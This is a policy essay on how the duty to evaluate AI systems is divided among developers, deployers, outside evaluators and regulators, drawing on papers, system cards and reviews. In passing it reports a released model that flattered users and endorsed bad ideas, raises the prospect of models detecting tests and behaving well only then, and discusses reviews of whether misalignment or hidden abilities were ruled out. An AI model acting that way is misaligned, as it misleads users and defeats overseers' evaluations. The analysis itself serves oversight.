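# Who should evaluate AI systems: dividing the duty among developers, deployers and regulators

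## What evaluating an AI system involves and who could do it

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system measures how the system performs or what effects it has. Companies run evaluations to improve a product or compare it with a rival's, and their customers run them to see whether the product suits a job. Safety evaluations check for harm or signs that a system could cause it. They have become a matter of public policy because people now rely on AI systems in medicine, law and education, where errors can affect patients or pupils who had no part in choosing the system. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about who must carry out these evaluations and who is accountable when nobody does.

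An AI system consists of a model, which is a program that a company trains on large amounts of data, and the instructions, filters and software tools around it. Many recent models are general-purpose models, which customers can adapt to so many tasks that the company that trained the model cannot list its uses in advance. This makes them hard to test. The same model may draft a contract for one customer and tutor a child for the next, so a tester cannot check it against one known purpose, as an engineer can with a car's brakes. Frontier models are the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time.

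### Three kinds of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, breaks a typical test into steps. Testers pick a target, such as a particular risk of harm, turn it into something they can observe and count, and measure it. Somebody then compares the result with a standard such as "fair" or "safe enough", which people have to supply because the measurement does not contain it. For example, knowing that a model gives false answers to 4 per cent of a set of medical questions does not settle whether anyone should release it, or to whom. Testers can also probe a system without a fixed target, and what they find often suggests the next directed test.

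The same researchers sort evaluations into three kinds by what the testers examine, using misinformation as their example. A capability evaluation tests what a model or system can do, and what outputs it produces, apart from any particular use. For misinformation, the testers might ask the model factual questions and count the false answers.

Whether a false answer misleads someone depends on who reads it, in what setting, and whether it is labeled as machine-made. A human-interaction evaluation therefore tests what happens when particular people use the system for a particular purpose. For example, researchers might give the system to a group of users and record how many of them believe its false statements.

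A systemic-impact evaluation studies a system's effects on institutions, the economy or society. For misinformation, that could mean tracking whether trust in the news media falls as machine-written articles spread. The result depends partly on things no AI company controls, such as whether a country has effective fact-checkers.

The three kinds of evaluation overlap. In adversarial testing, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They measure a capability if they record what the system produced, and they learn something about human interaction if they record how much effort a person needed to get that output. The three kinds also don't follow a fixed order, since economists can estimate a model's likely effect on an industry from comparable technologies before anyone releases the model.

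Capability tests have dominated in practice. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a count from December 2023 in which fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations took account of how people interact with a system and fewer than 10 per cent considered its wider context. These shares may have changed since. The paper also argues for continuing to measure after release, as medicine does, because some side effects appear only once many people take a drug. For example, reports to an American vaccine database helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and health authorities responded with a warning and new dosing advice for the group most affected, boys aged 12 to 17. Such monitoring needs reports from the people who use and administer a product, and the maker may not have those reports.

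### The parties

Suppose a bank puts an AI assistant on its website to answer questions about mortgages. The company that trained the underlying model is a developer, as is any organisation that builds a complete AI system. (European Union law calls the party that puts a model or system on the market a "provider".) The application developer is a software firm that took the model, added instructions and a link to current interest rates, perhaps trained it further, and sold the result to the bank. The bank is the deployer because it uses the assistant in its own work.

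Other parties are outside this supply chain. A regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce rules, such as the authority that supervises the bank. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models, usually without power to enforce anything. Britain's AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An outside evaluator is any person or organisation that tests a system but neither built it nor uses it, such as the research group METR, which tests frontier models for several companies.

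One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic is a developer because it trains the Claude models. It also sells Claude Security, a product that runs on one of those models and scans software for weaknesses, and its own staff use the models at work. A system card is a developer's public account of how it tested a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers the product and the monitoring of internal use as well as the tests of the model itself. A company can also take on another role gradually. If the bank trained its mortgage assistant further on its own customer records, it would take on part of the application developer's role, and it would have changed the system that earlier testers examined.

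The parties also want different things from a test. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* points out that developers use some tests to steer improvement, deployers want to know whether a system fits a specific purpose, and governance researchers look for misuse or loss of control. A test that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another. Once a developer has tuned a model to do well on a test, a good score is weak evidence for anyone else.

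### Five tasks inside one duty

Evaluating an AI system involves at least five tasks: designing the test, collecting the evidence, judging it, paying for the work and acting on the result. Different parties can do each of these, and people arguing about who should evaluate often leave unclear which task they mean. People also use "audit", "evaluation", "red-teaming" (another name for adversarial testing) and "assurance" interchangeably while pursuing quite different aims, according to *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group in Washington.

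Whoever designs the test chooses which risk to look for, how to measure it, and which version of the system to examine. These choices limit what anyone can find. According to Bogen, an assessment's independence depends largely on whether the company being assessed decides which systems the assessors see, which questions they may ask, and how much of the findings the public can read.

Collecting the evidence means running the test and recording what happens. The evaluator needs access to the model, and the public version may not be enough. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of helping, so developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

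Judging a test result is a separate step from running the test, even when the same staff do both. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The score fell within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have hit its ceiling and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons may be sound, but someone else judging the same score could have reached a different conclusion.

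Evaluators can judge an AI system without testing it. For Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, staff at a research centre compared an Anthropic system card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google, without running the models. They assessed how transparent and checkable the documents were, a narrower question than whether the models are safe.

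One party can also both design an evaluation and judge the results, and critics object to this in governments as well as in companies. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told federal agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that under the order the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch a mistake.

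Who pays for testing matters because testing is no longer cheap. In 2022, Stanford researchers ran HELM, a large collection of standard tests, on 30 models. According to Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, a single run required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the freely available ones, even though Anthropic and Microsoft waived their charges. Whoever pays doesn't have to do the testing, since a developer can hire an outside firm and a government can fund its own institute.

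Acting on a result can mean fixing the system, delaying its release, restricting who may use it or withdrawing it. Manheim holds that information that doesn't change what anyone does has no value in a formal sense, and that evaluations therefore need a company policy or a law that specifies what must be done in response to the results. Acting on results is the hardest task to hand to outsiders, because an evaluator without legal powers can report a danger to the developer or the public, but only the developer, or a government with authority over it, can stop the release.

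### Performing a test and ensuring that it is done

A duty to perform a test differs from a duty to see that someone performs it. In Britain, a car more than three years old must pass a yearly roadworthiness test. An authorised garage carries out the test, but the owner is legally responsible for having it done.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues make the same distinction for AI. They give developers the primary responsibility for evaluating the systems they build, but also see good reasons for independent auditors to test capabilities. In every case, they ask the developer to make sure that somebody has checked the system's capabilities for safety, but they leave open who runs the test. The primary duty, in this sense, is to make sure that an evaluation is done, whoever carries it out, and to be accountable if it is not. Being accountable means having to explain one's conduct to another party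 that can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

Performing a test takes skilled staff, computing power and access to the system. A party without these can still fulfill the duty to ensure that testing happens if it can commission the work or refuse to go ahead without it. For example, the software firm that built the mortgage assistant may be unable to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, but it can decline to build on a model whose developer shows no test results.

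A scheme can also assign someone to perform an evaluation without making anyone responsible for ensuring that it happens. Executive Order 14409 assigns federal agencies to test models, but developers choose whether to submit them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that if major developers decline to take part, the review does not cover their models.

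### The question in dispute

"Developers should evaluate their models" may mean that a developer must make sure evaluation happens, that its own staff should run the tests, or that it should judge the results and use them to decide whether to release the model. Self-evaluation, the evaluation of a system by the company that built it, usually combines all three. A person can consistently hold that developers must arrange and pay for thorough testing and that someone else should decide whether the results are good enough.

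Much of the disagreement comes from treating "developers should evaluate" and "developers should judge their own results" as one claim. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. If a company understands its model better than any outsider, that is a good reason to involve its engineers in testing, but little reason to expect its executives to interpret an unwelcome result fairly. Similarly, showing that companies judge their own results leniently wouldn't prove that outsiders can build better tests.

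Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues argue that evaluation is never neutral, since choosing what to measure already involves a judgment about which harms matter. A developer that designs every test therefore still influences the verdict, even if it leaves that verdict to others. Bogen recommends that evaluators define the acceptable range of results before they run a test. This would reduce the temptation to move the threshold after seeing the score, but it would not help with a risk that nobody chose to test for.

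The question is which party should take on each of the five tasks, and which party must answer for any left undone. The answer may vary with the kind of evaluation, and Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues match different kinds to different parties.

### Who tests frontier models now

In 2026 frontier developers run most of the tests on their own models, while outside evaluators and government bodies test some models by agreement. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, and reports that outside evaluators' findings contribute to its risk assessments and its decision to launch. METR tested that model and its successor, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the successor's results in November. Britain's AI Security Institute and the outside evaluator Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.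 In the United States, CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Executive Order 14409 lets developers give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing. The administration settled the details in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Access by agreement can also lapse. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of the British institute's pre-release testing, although the institute had tested Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The Trump administration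 had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, and reportedly withdrew the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

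## The argument that developers know and control what they build

The usual case for giving developers the main duty rests on what they know and what they can do. Weidinger and colleagues put it in a single sentence of their 2023 paper: developers have "primary responsibility" for evaluating an AI system because of their "knowledge and autonomy over what they are building". They cite three works in support and do not spell out the reasoning. Written out, it runs as follows:

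1. A party is responsible for evaluating a system to the extent that it knows about the system and controls it.
2. Developers know more about their systems, and control them more, than anyone else does.
3. So the primary duty to evaluate those systems falls on developers.

Premise 1 is an ethical claim and premise 2 a factual one, so a critic can accept one and reject the other. Premise 1 also has to be comparative. If knowledge and control were only minimum conditions, every party with enough of both would be responsible, and the premise would not establish whose duty comes first. Weidinger and colleagues do compare parties, holding that primary responsibility depends on who is best placed to carry out an evaluation. They mention in-house expertise, proprietary infrastructure and established practice as advantages, so their argument is partly about competence.

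### Knowledge and control as conditions of responsibility

The two conditions, knowledge and control, go back to Aristotle, who held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people do not deserve blame for what they do in ignorance or under compulsion. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because someone switched the labels lacks knowledge, and one who is forced to give it lacks control. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, applies both conditions to AI. He assumes that only humans can be responsible agents, so the system cannot be blamed.

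Aristotle applied the conditions of control and knowledge to past conduct, whereas a duty to evaluate concerns the future. The control condition is easy to apply here, since requiring a party to test a system it cannot access would be pointless. The knowledge condition is harder to apply, because a developer that already knew how its model behaved would have no need to test it.

The argument works better if it is about developers' ability to find out what their models can do. A developer knows what data it used, how it trained the model and what went wrong with earlier versions, which helps its staff work out where to look. They can also examine the model's internal workings, which a customer usually can't. This is a weaker claim, but it still holds if a developer turns out not to have known about something its model could do.

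### What responsible innovation supports

Two of the three works that Weidinger and colleagues cite are about responsible innovation, an approach to steering new science and technology before harm occurs. *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) divides the approach into four dimensions. The table applies them to a developer, or anyone else, who has to evaluate an AI tutor for schools.

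| Dimension | Meaning | What it would ask of an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Asking "what if" questions about possible effects, without claiming to predict them | Test for uses that nobody intended, such as pupils having the tutor write their homework |
| Reflexivity | Examining one's own assumptions and the limits of one's knowledge | State what the tests leave out, and explain why they measure exam scores and not, say, curiosity |
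| Inclusion | Bringing the public and affected people into the discussion early | Let pupils, parents and teachers help choose which harms to test for |
| Responsiveness | Changing course in the light of new knowledge or other people's views | Redesign or delay the tutor when the findings call for it |

Developers are well placed to anticipate risks, at least those that follow from a system's design, and to respond to them, because they can change the system. Inclusion, by definition, requires other people. Reflexivity is difficult for a team alone, since its members may never notice an assumption they all share.

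Stilgoe and colleagues also describe responsibility as collective, shared by scientists, funders, companies and others. They borrow the sociologist Ulrich Beck's phrase "organised irresponsibility" for systems in which harm results although no individual behaves badly. Their 2013 framework doesn't give developers the leading role, but it is compatible with a developer-first rule if "primary" means that the developer must start the work and see that the others do their part. The argument for adding that role is that people who share a duty without a leader tend to wait for one another.

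The project on which Stilgoe and colleagues tried out their ideas also divided the work between the people who knew most about the equipment, who supplied evidence, and others who judged that evidence and could stop the trial. British researchers planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above the ground, to test equipment that might one day spray sunlight-reflecting particles into the stratosphere. Their public funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), required them to submit evidence on five criteria to an independent panel. The panel was satisfied about safety and legal compliance, but wanted more work on how the team communicated its purpose, reviewed possible applications and understood public views. EPSRC postponed the trial, and the project's leader cancelled it in 2012, partly because of concern about a patent application.

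In *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation*, Owen, Pansera and colleagues (2020) studied how EPSRC and the universities it funds took up responsible innovation. From 2013 the council expected researchers to consider the wider effects of their work, but it left them and their universities to decide how. No more than 1.5 per cent of grant applications mentioned responsible innovation in any year. Only eight applications in which researchers chose their own topic mentioned it in about eight years. EPSRC had also encouraged 115 doctoral training centres to teach the subject. In a 2016 review, 91 per cent of them reported some activity related to ethics, but only 3.5 per cent reported specific training in responsible innovation along the lines of EPSRC's framework. Interviewees said that researchers' careers did not benefit from such work and that some colleagues saw it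 as outside interference.

Universities aren't AI companies, and a keyword search misses researchers who do similar things under another name. Even so, the study gives little support to a developer-first rule, because it shows that people who knew their own work in detail, and were free to decide how to do it, mostly did not take up a wider responsibility while it was optional. Owen and colleagues recommend firmer rules, and in 2018 EPSRC made the training compulsory for new doctoral centres.

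The remaining citation is Dignum (2019), a book on responsible AI in which the computer scientist Virginia Dignum develops the principles of accountability, responsibility and transparency. Her earlier article on the same principles, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, 2017), calls for training that makes researchers and developers aware of their responsibility for systems that directly affect society. But it leaves questions of liability to governments and citizens. If a self-driving car injures a pedestrian, those who might be to blame include the makers of its sensors and software, the authorities that allowed it on the road and the owner who adjusted its settings. Dignum clearly supports the view that developers have a responsibility, but the further claim that theirs is the primary one has to rest on the argument rather than the citations.

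### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing strengthens that case. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma in governing new technology. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they don't know its effects well enough to see what needs changing. Once the effects are plain, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. For example, whole cities depended on driving by the time smog revealed one of the harms of cars.

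Testing eases the dilemma because it provides some of the missing knowledge while change is still easy. An AI model is easiest to change before and during training, when often only the developer has it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends that developers test earlier and smaller models before a large training run, use the results to forecast what the new model will do, and repeat the tests at intervals during training. If the results are worrying, the developer can pause the run, change the data or the training method, or settle for a weaker model. An outsider who first sees the finished product can only advise on whether and how to release it.

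The dilemma also limits what early testing can achieve. Some effects depend on what millions of people do with a system, and no one can observe them in a laboratory beforehand. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct over decisions that depend on good forecasts. Shevlane and colleagues similarly ask developers to widen access in stages as evidence of safety accumulates, and to keep monitoring the model so that they can restrict or withdraw it.

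Since developers can let outsiders test a model before its release, the argument from timing shows only that they must make early testing happen.

### Many hands and the need for a second party

Naming a single duty-holder also helps with the problem of "many hands", in which many people contribute to an outcome and it can be hard to hold any of them to account. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of faulty software, missing safety devices and poor handling of early complaints. She described three other barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer for human decisions, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for what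 it does.

AI supply chains have all four problems. Suppose a bank's mortgage assistant misstates the penalty for early repayment. The bank may blame the model, the model's developer may blame instructions that a software firm added, and the software firm may blame an out-of-date document from the bank. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists questions that computing raises for philosophers, including how far and for how long developers are responsible for the harmful effects of their products.

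If a rule makes one party responsible for testing in advance, that party can't say it expected someone else to do it. This would be a good reason to give one party the primary duty even if several parties knew the same amount. The developer is a natural choice for faults in the model itself, because it is the one company involved in every product that uses the model.

Accountability requires both a party with a duty and someone that party must answer to. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens called these the actor and the forum. A developer that relies on self-evaluation alone has no forum to answer to, even if it is perfectly honest. The effect of its commercial interests on its judgment is a separate problem.

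Companies can create a partial forum internally. Shevlane and colleagues suggest an evaluation group that is independent of the teams building the models and reports directly to the organisation's leaders. Such a group can hold engineers to account, but the company as a whole still answers to no one. Publishing the results doesn't solve this. Bovens distinguished transparency from accountability because openness doesn't guarantee scrutiny by any particular forum. A system card is useful to a regulator that can ban a product or a customer that can refuse it, but publishing one doesn't give anyone those powers.

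Self-evaluation can be part of holding a developer accountable, provided that someone else can question the results and act on them. That forum doesn't have to run tests itself. Coeckelbergh would extend this accountability to the people a system affects, who may demand reasons for decisions others made with it. A developer that has never studied how its system behaves will struggle to provide those reasons.

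### Who profits, and who must prove safety

Fairness is another reason to put the duty on developers, regardless of what they know. A developer that sells access to a model earns money while exposing other people to risks, and it seems fair that whoever creates a risk should pay to control it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted this idea for pollution in 1972 as the "polluter pays" principle.

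A related idea, that those who benefit should pay, can lead to a different answer. A university laboratory that gives a model away may create a risk without making any profit, while a bank that replaces call-centre staff profits from a model it did not help create. On this view, the bank owes part of the bill for testing, and so perhaps does a public that gains from better medicine. If those who create the risk should pay, the developer is more clearly responsible, although a clinic that puts a general chatbot in front of patients also creates a new risk. Economists ask instead who can prevent the harm most cheaply.

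Both principles settle only who pays for the tests.

A government could go further and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to release a model, requiring them to show first that it is safe enough. American drug law has similarly required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug since 1938, and evidence that it works since 1962. The rule matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was when Anthropic classed its test of Mythos 5.1's ability to run an influence campaign as inconclusive. A result like that allows a release to go ahead if critics have to prove danger, but a developer that has to prove safety would need a better test or other evidence before releasing the model.

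Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend an "affirmative safety" approach, which asks developers to show that their models stay within acceptable limits of risk. Because estimates of rare catastrophes are so uncertain, they advise leaving a margin of safety. They also want several parties to deliberate about the limits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to defining thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from a range of trusted actors. Who sets the limits matters, because a duty to show safety does little to constrain a developer that can choose its own standard of proof.

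No developer can prove that a system is completely safe. Weidinger and colleagues point out that an evaluation covers only some of the ways a system could cause harm, and that people don't test for failures they haven't imagined. Somebody therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough. In their view, such thresholds are legitimate only if they come from suitable institutions or processes, such as expert groups, democratic bodies or fair deliberation that includes the people affected. Delay also causes harm, because patients who would have benefited from a good diagnostic system go without it while testing continues. This is a reason to demand more proof where the possible harm is worse, and less for a system that recommends films.

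### The special responsibility of frontier developers

Shevlane and colleagues, who included academics and staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, apply these considerations to the most capable models. They focus on extreme risks, meaning harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They hold that frontier developers "currently have a special responsibility to support work on model evaluations" for such risks. They reason that these companies have resources many others lack, including access to the newest models and technical expertise, and are the most likely to develop or release a dangerous system by accident.

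These reasons appeal to both developers' ability and their role in creating risk, so the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on either. The conclusion is also narrower than the one Weidinger and colleagues reach. It gives developers a responsibility to support evaluation by funding research, adopting policies for responding to results, giving outsiders access and helping to educate policymakers. The word "currently" allows for this responsibility to shrink if other parties gain the access and skills they lack.

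Shevlane and colleagues, many of them from leading developers, think there is no substitute for a developer's own tests, because its researchers know the model's design and have deeper access than an outsider can get through a commercial interface. But they do not conclude that developers should be left to check themselves. In the same paper, they ask governments to require external audits of highly capable general-purpose models, and they say that in a mature system a developer might need approval from an auditor or regulator before starting a risky training run.

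The paper leaves out harms that depend mainly on wider social and economic forces, and harms that arise when a model does an important job badly. If a hospital's AI system calculates the wrong dose, this special responsibility doesn't apply, and any duty to have tested it must rest on the other arguments.

### What developers do not know

Premise 2 is easy to overstate. A model acquires its abilities in training rather than from developers writing its behaviour line by line, and Shevlane and colleagues note that these often include abilities its developer did not foresee. OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and a competitor found out something important about it two years later. Researchers at Google showed that large models, including GPT-3, did much better on reasoning problems if the prompt led them to work step by step. Future evaluators may also face models that detect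 when they are being tested and behave well because of it.

Developers know even less about how people use their systems. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that developers test general-purpose models on imagined uses, starting with the riskiest, but warn that this can't replace evaluating real ones. Application developers may hold the data on what customers do, which is one reason Weidinger and colleagues give different parties the lead for different kinds of evaluation.

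In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias drew the more radical conclusion that if the makers of a learning machine can't predict what it will do, they can't justly be held responsible for it, and perhaps no one can. He called this a "responsibility gap". If he is right, premise 1 undermines the argument it was meant to support, because developers are less responsible the less they understand their models.

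The reply is that people are sometimes to blame for their own ignorance. Aristotle noted that lawmakers doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, since the offender could have stayed sober. *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), an essay by the mathematician W. K. Clifford, offers a closer parallel. A shipowner has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of an expensive overhaul and sincerely believes the ship is sound when it sails. The ship sinks, and Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths. Clifford adds that he would have been no less guilty if the ship had arrived safely. A developer that skips a test it could have run is in the shipowner's position. It may be unable to predict a particular output, but it chose to release the model without finding out more.

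This reply covers only faults that testing could have revealed. If no one knew of a test that would have exposed a fault, the developer's ignorance of it may be a genuine excuse. The philosopher Gideon Rosen went further in 2003, arguing that we can blame someone for being ignorant only if they earlier failed to find out, and that if they didn't realise at the time that they ought to investigate, the same excuse covers that failure too. His argument might protect an amateur who has no idea that models can be dangerous, but it gives little excuse to a frontier developer, which knows that its tests have gaps even if it doesn't know what they miss. That knowledge gives the developer reason to start with a small release and watch closely.

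### What developers cannot control

Developers have less control over a model after release, and how much less depends on how they release it. A developer that offers a model through its own servers can monitor requests, add filters, replace the model or switch it off. It has less influence over what an application developer builds around the model, and very little over whether a bank's staff check the model's answers.

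If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explains that the developer then can't take the model back, and that users can disable its safeguards or train it further to add dangerous capabilities. The developer can issue a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and people who want to exploit a flaw have good reason not to. Test results for the model with its safeguards may therefore not hold for the copies people use. Publication also lets many more people examine the model and find its flaws, but Seger and colleagues warn that flaws in such models are often hard to fix.

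A developer may still have a duty after it gives up control of a model, because it had full control when it decided to publish and can be asked to justify that decision. If anything, it needs to test more before publishing, because it won't get another chance. Seger and colleagues want the risk assessment to consider how others might alter the model to misuse it. In practice, testers would have to remove the safeguards themselves and retrain the model as an attacker might.

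After a model is published, premise 1 applies to whoever now has the knowledge and control. A firm that trains the model further on medical records knows what it changed and can test the result, while the original developer may not know the firm exists.

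## What happens when developers test their own models

A developer that finds a serious danger in its own model may have to delay a product, pay for stronger safeguards or lose customers to a rival, so it benefits from finding none. This conflict of interest can bias the results even when everyone involved is honest, because testing a model takes many judgment calls, and people tend to make them in favour of the answer they hope for.

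### Where bias can enter

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone break into a company's network. The table lists the decisions the developer has to make.

| Decision | Choice that would make release easier | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks to test | Skip a risk that has no accepted test | Which topics are missing, if the company publishes a list |
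| How hard to push the model | Allow few attempts, weak tools or no extra training | Very little, unless the company describes the effort in detail |
| What score counts as dangerous | Set the threshold high, or raise it later | The threshold and any change to it, if the company publishes both |
| What to publish | Summarise, or omit awkward results | That a section is thin, but rarely what it lacks |
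| Whether the result delays release | Class a worrying result as inconclusive | The release date, but not the discussion behind it |

Outsiders have the most trouble checking how much effort the testers made. To bring out a model's full ability, testers have to try different prompts, add software tools and sometimes train the model further. If they stop early, the model gets a low score, and the reported result looks the same as one from a weak model. Only someone who repeats the test with more effort would find that the model can do more.

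Changes to thresholds are easier to track. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers changes to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Publishing such changes lets critics object, but the company can still overrule them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts one such dispute. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, complained that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

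A company can also make a bad release decision without hiding anything. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Some of its expert testers had said that the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the standard tests and a trial with users looked good. Within days the company withdrew the update because the model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI described these events in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and admitted that none of the tests it used to decide on releases specifically measured flattery.

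Medicine has a much longer record of companies testing their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who paid for them. Industry-funded studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. The usual checks for flawed methods did not explain the difference. Companies may fund more trials of products that work, but if the difference does reflect bias, readers may not be able to detect it from a study's methods section.

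### What developers report

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measured one of the five decisions, what to publish, on a large scale. It examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, for evaluations of seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators. A report scored 0 on a topic if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

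Part of this gap comes from how the comparison was made. The team searched for outsiders' papers by topic, so a paper on bias was bound to score well on bias, while a developer's report on a whole model got a zero for every topic it skipped. The scores also measure detail rather than quality, so a thorough description of a poor test would score well.

Developers' reporting has become less detailed in some areas. Their reports on environmental costs scored an average of 2.25 for the four models in the sample from the third quarter of 2022, and 0.18 for the eleven from the same quarter of 2025. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release in the study, and Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. The decline was not steady, though. The average score for bias fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and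 rose to 1.09 in the next, and the mix of companies changes from quarter to quarter.

The team also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies had stopped reporting on their environmental impact because the subject had become sensitive. Other gaps exist because nobody has reliable methods for measuring certain privacy risks. A lack of methods does not explain the gaps in environmental reporting, since the industry used to report this information.

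Outsiders cannot fill all of these gaps. They can test a published model for bias, but only the developer knows how much computing power it used or what it paid its data labellers. Developers included anything about labour in 8 per cent of their reports, and outsiders produced almost nothing on it.

Reuel and colleagues left out tests for dangers such as biological weapons, which frontier developers cover at length in their system cards. But a broader survey had similar results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, from training data to effects after release. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the index added new questions and companies. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, so companies can evidently disclose more if they want to.

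### A plausible answer on weak evidence

Even if a company disclosed everything, its evidence might not support its conclusion. METR has examined this question several times for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 argues that misalignment in its models, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

The company claims that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that runs throughout a model's behaviour. It adds that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger. It supports the claim about missed misalignment with experience from earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, and tests of its current models.

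Three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

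The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and described their effort as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. After the company commented, METR made small changes to wording and method that did not alter its conclusions.

Their doubt about the methods matters more than their agreement with the answer, because an evaluation can reach the right answer and still give people almost no reason to believe it. Suppose a reader is 80 per cent confident that the risk is low, and a company's method would return "low risk" 95 times out of 100 when the risk is low and 90 times out of 100 when it is high. After reading the company's report, the reader should be about 81 per cent confident. If the method would return "low risk" only 10 times out of 100 when the risk is high, the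 same report should raise the reader's confidence to 97 per cent.

Weak evidence also causes problems later. If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because they lack certain abilities, that reason will no longer hold as they improve, and Anthropic could not tell when this had happened from a method that cannot detect higher risk.

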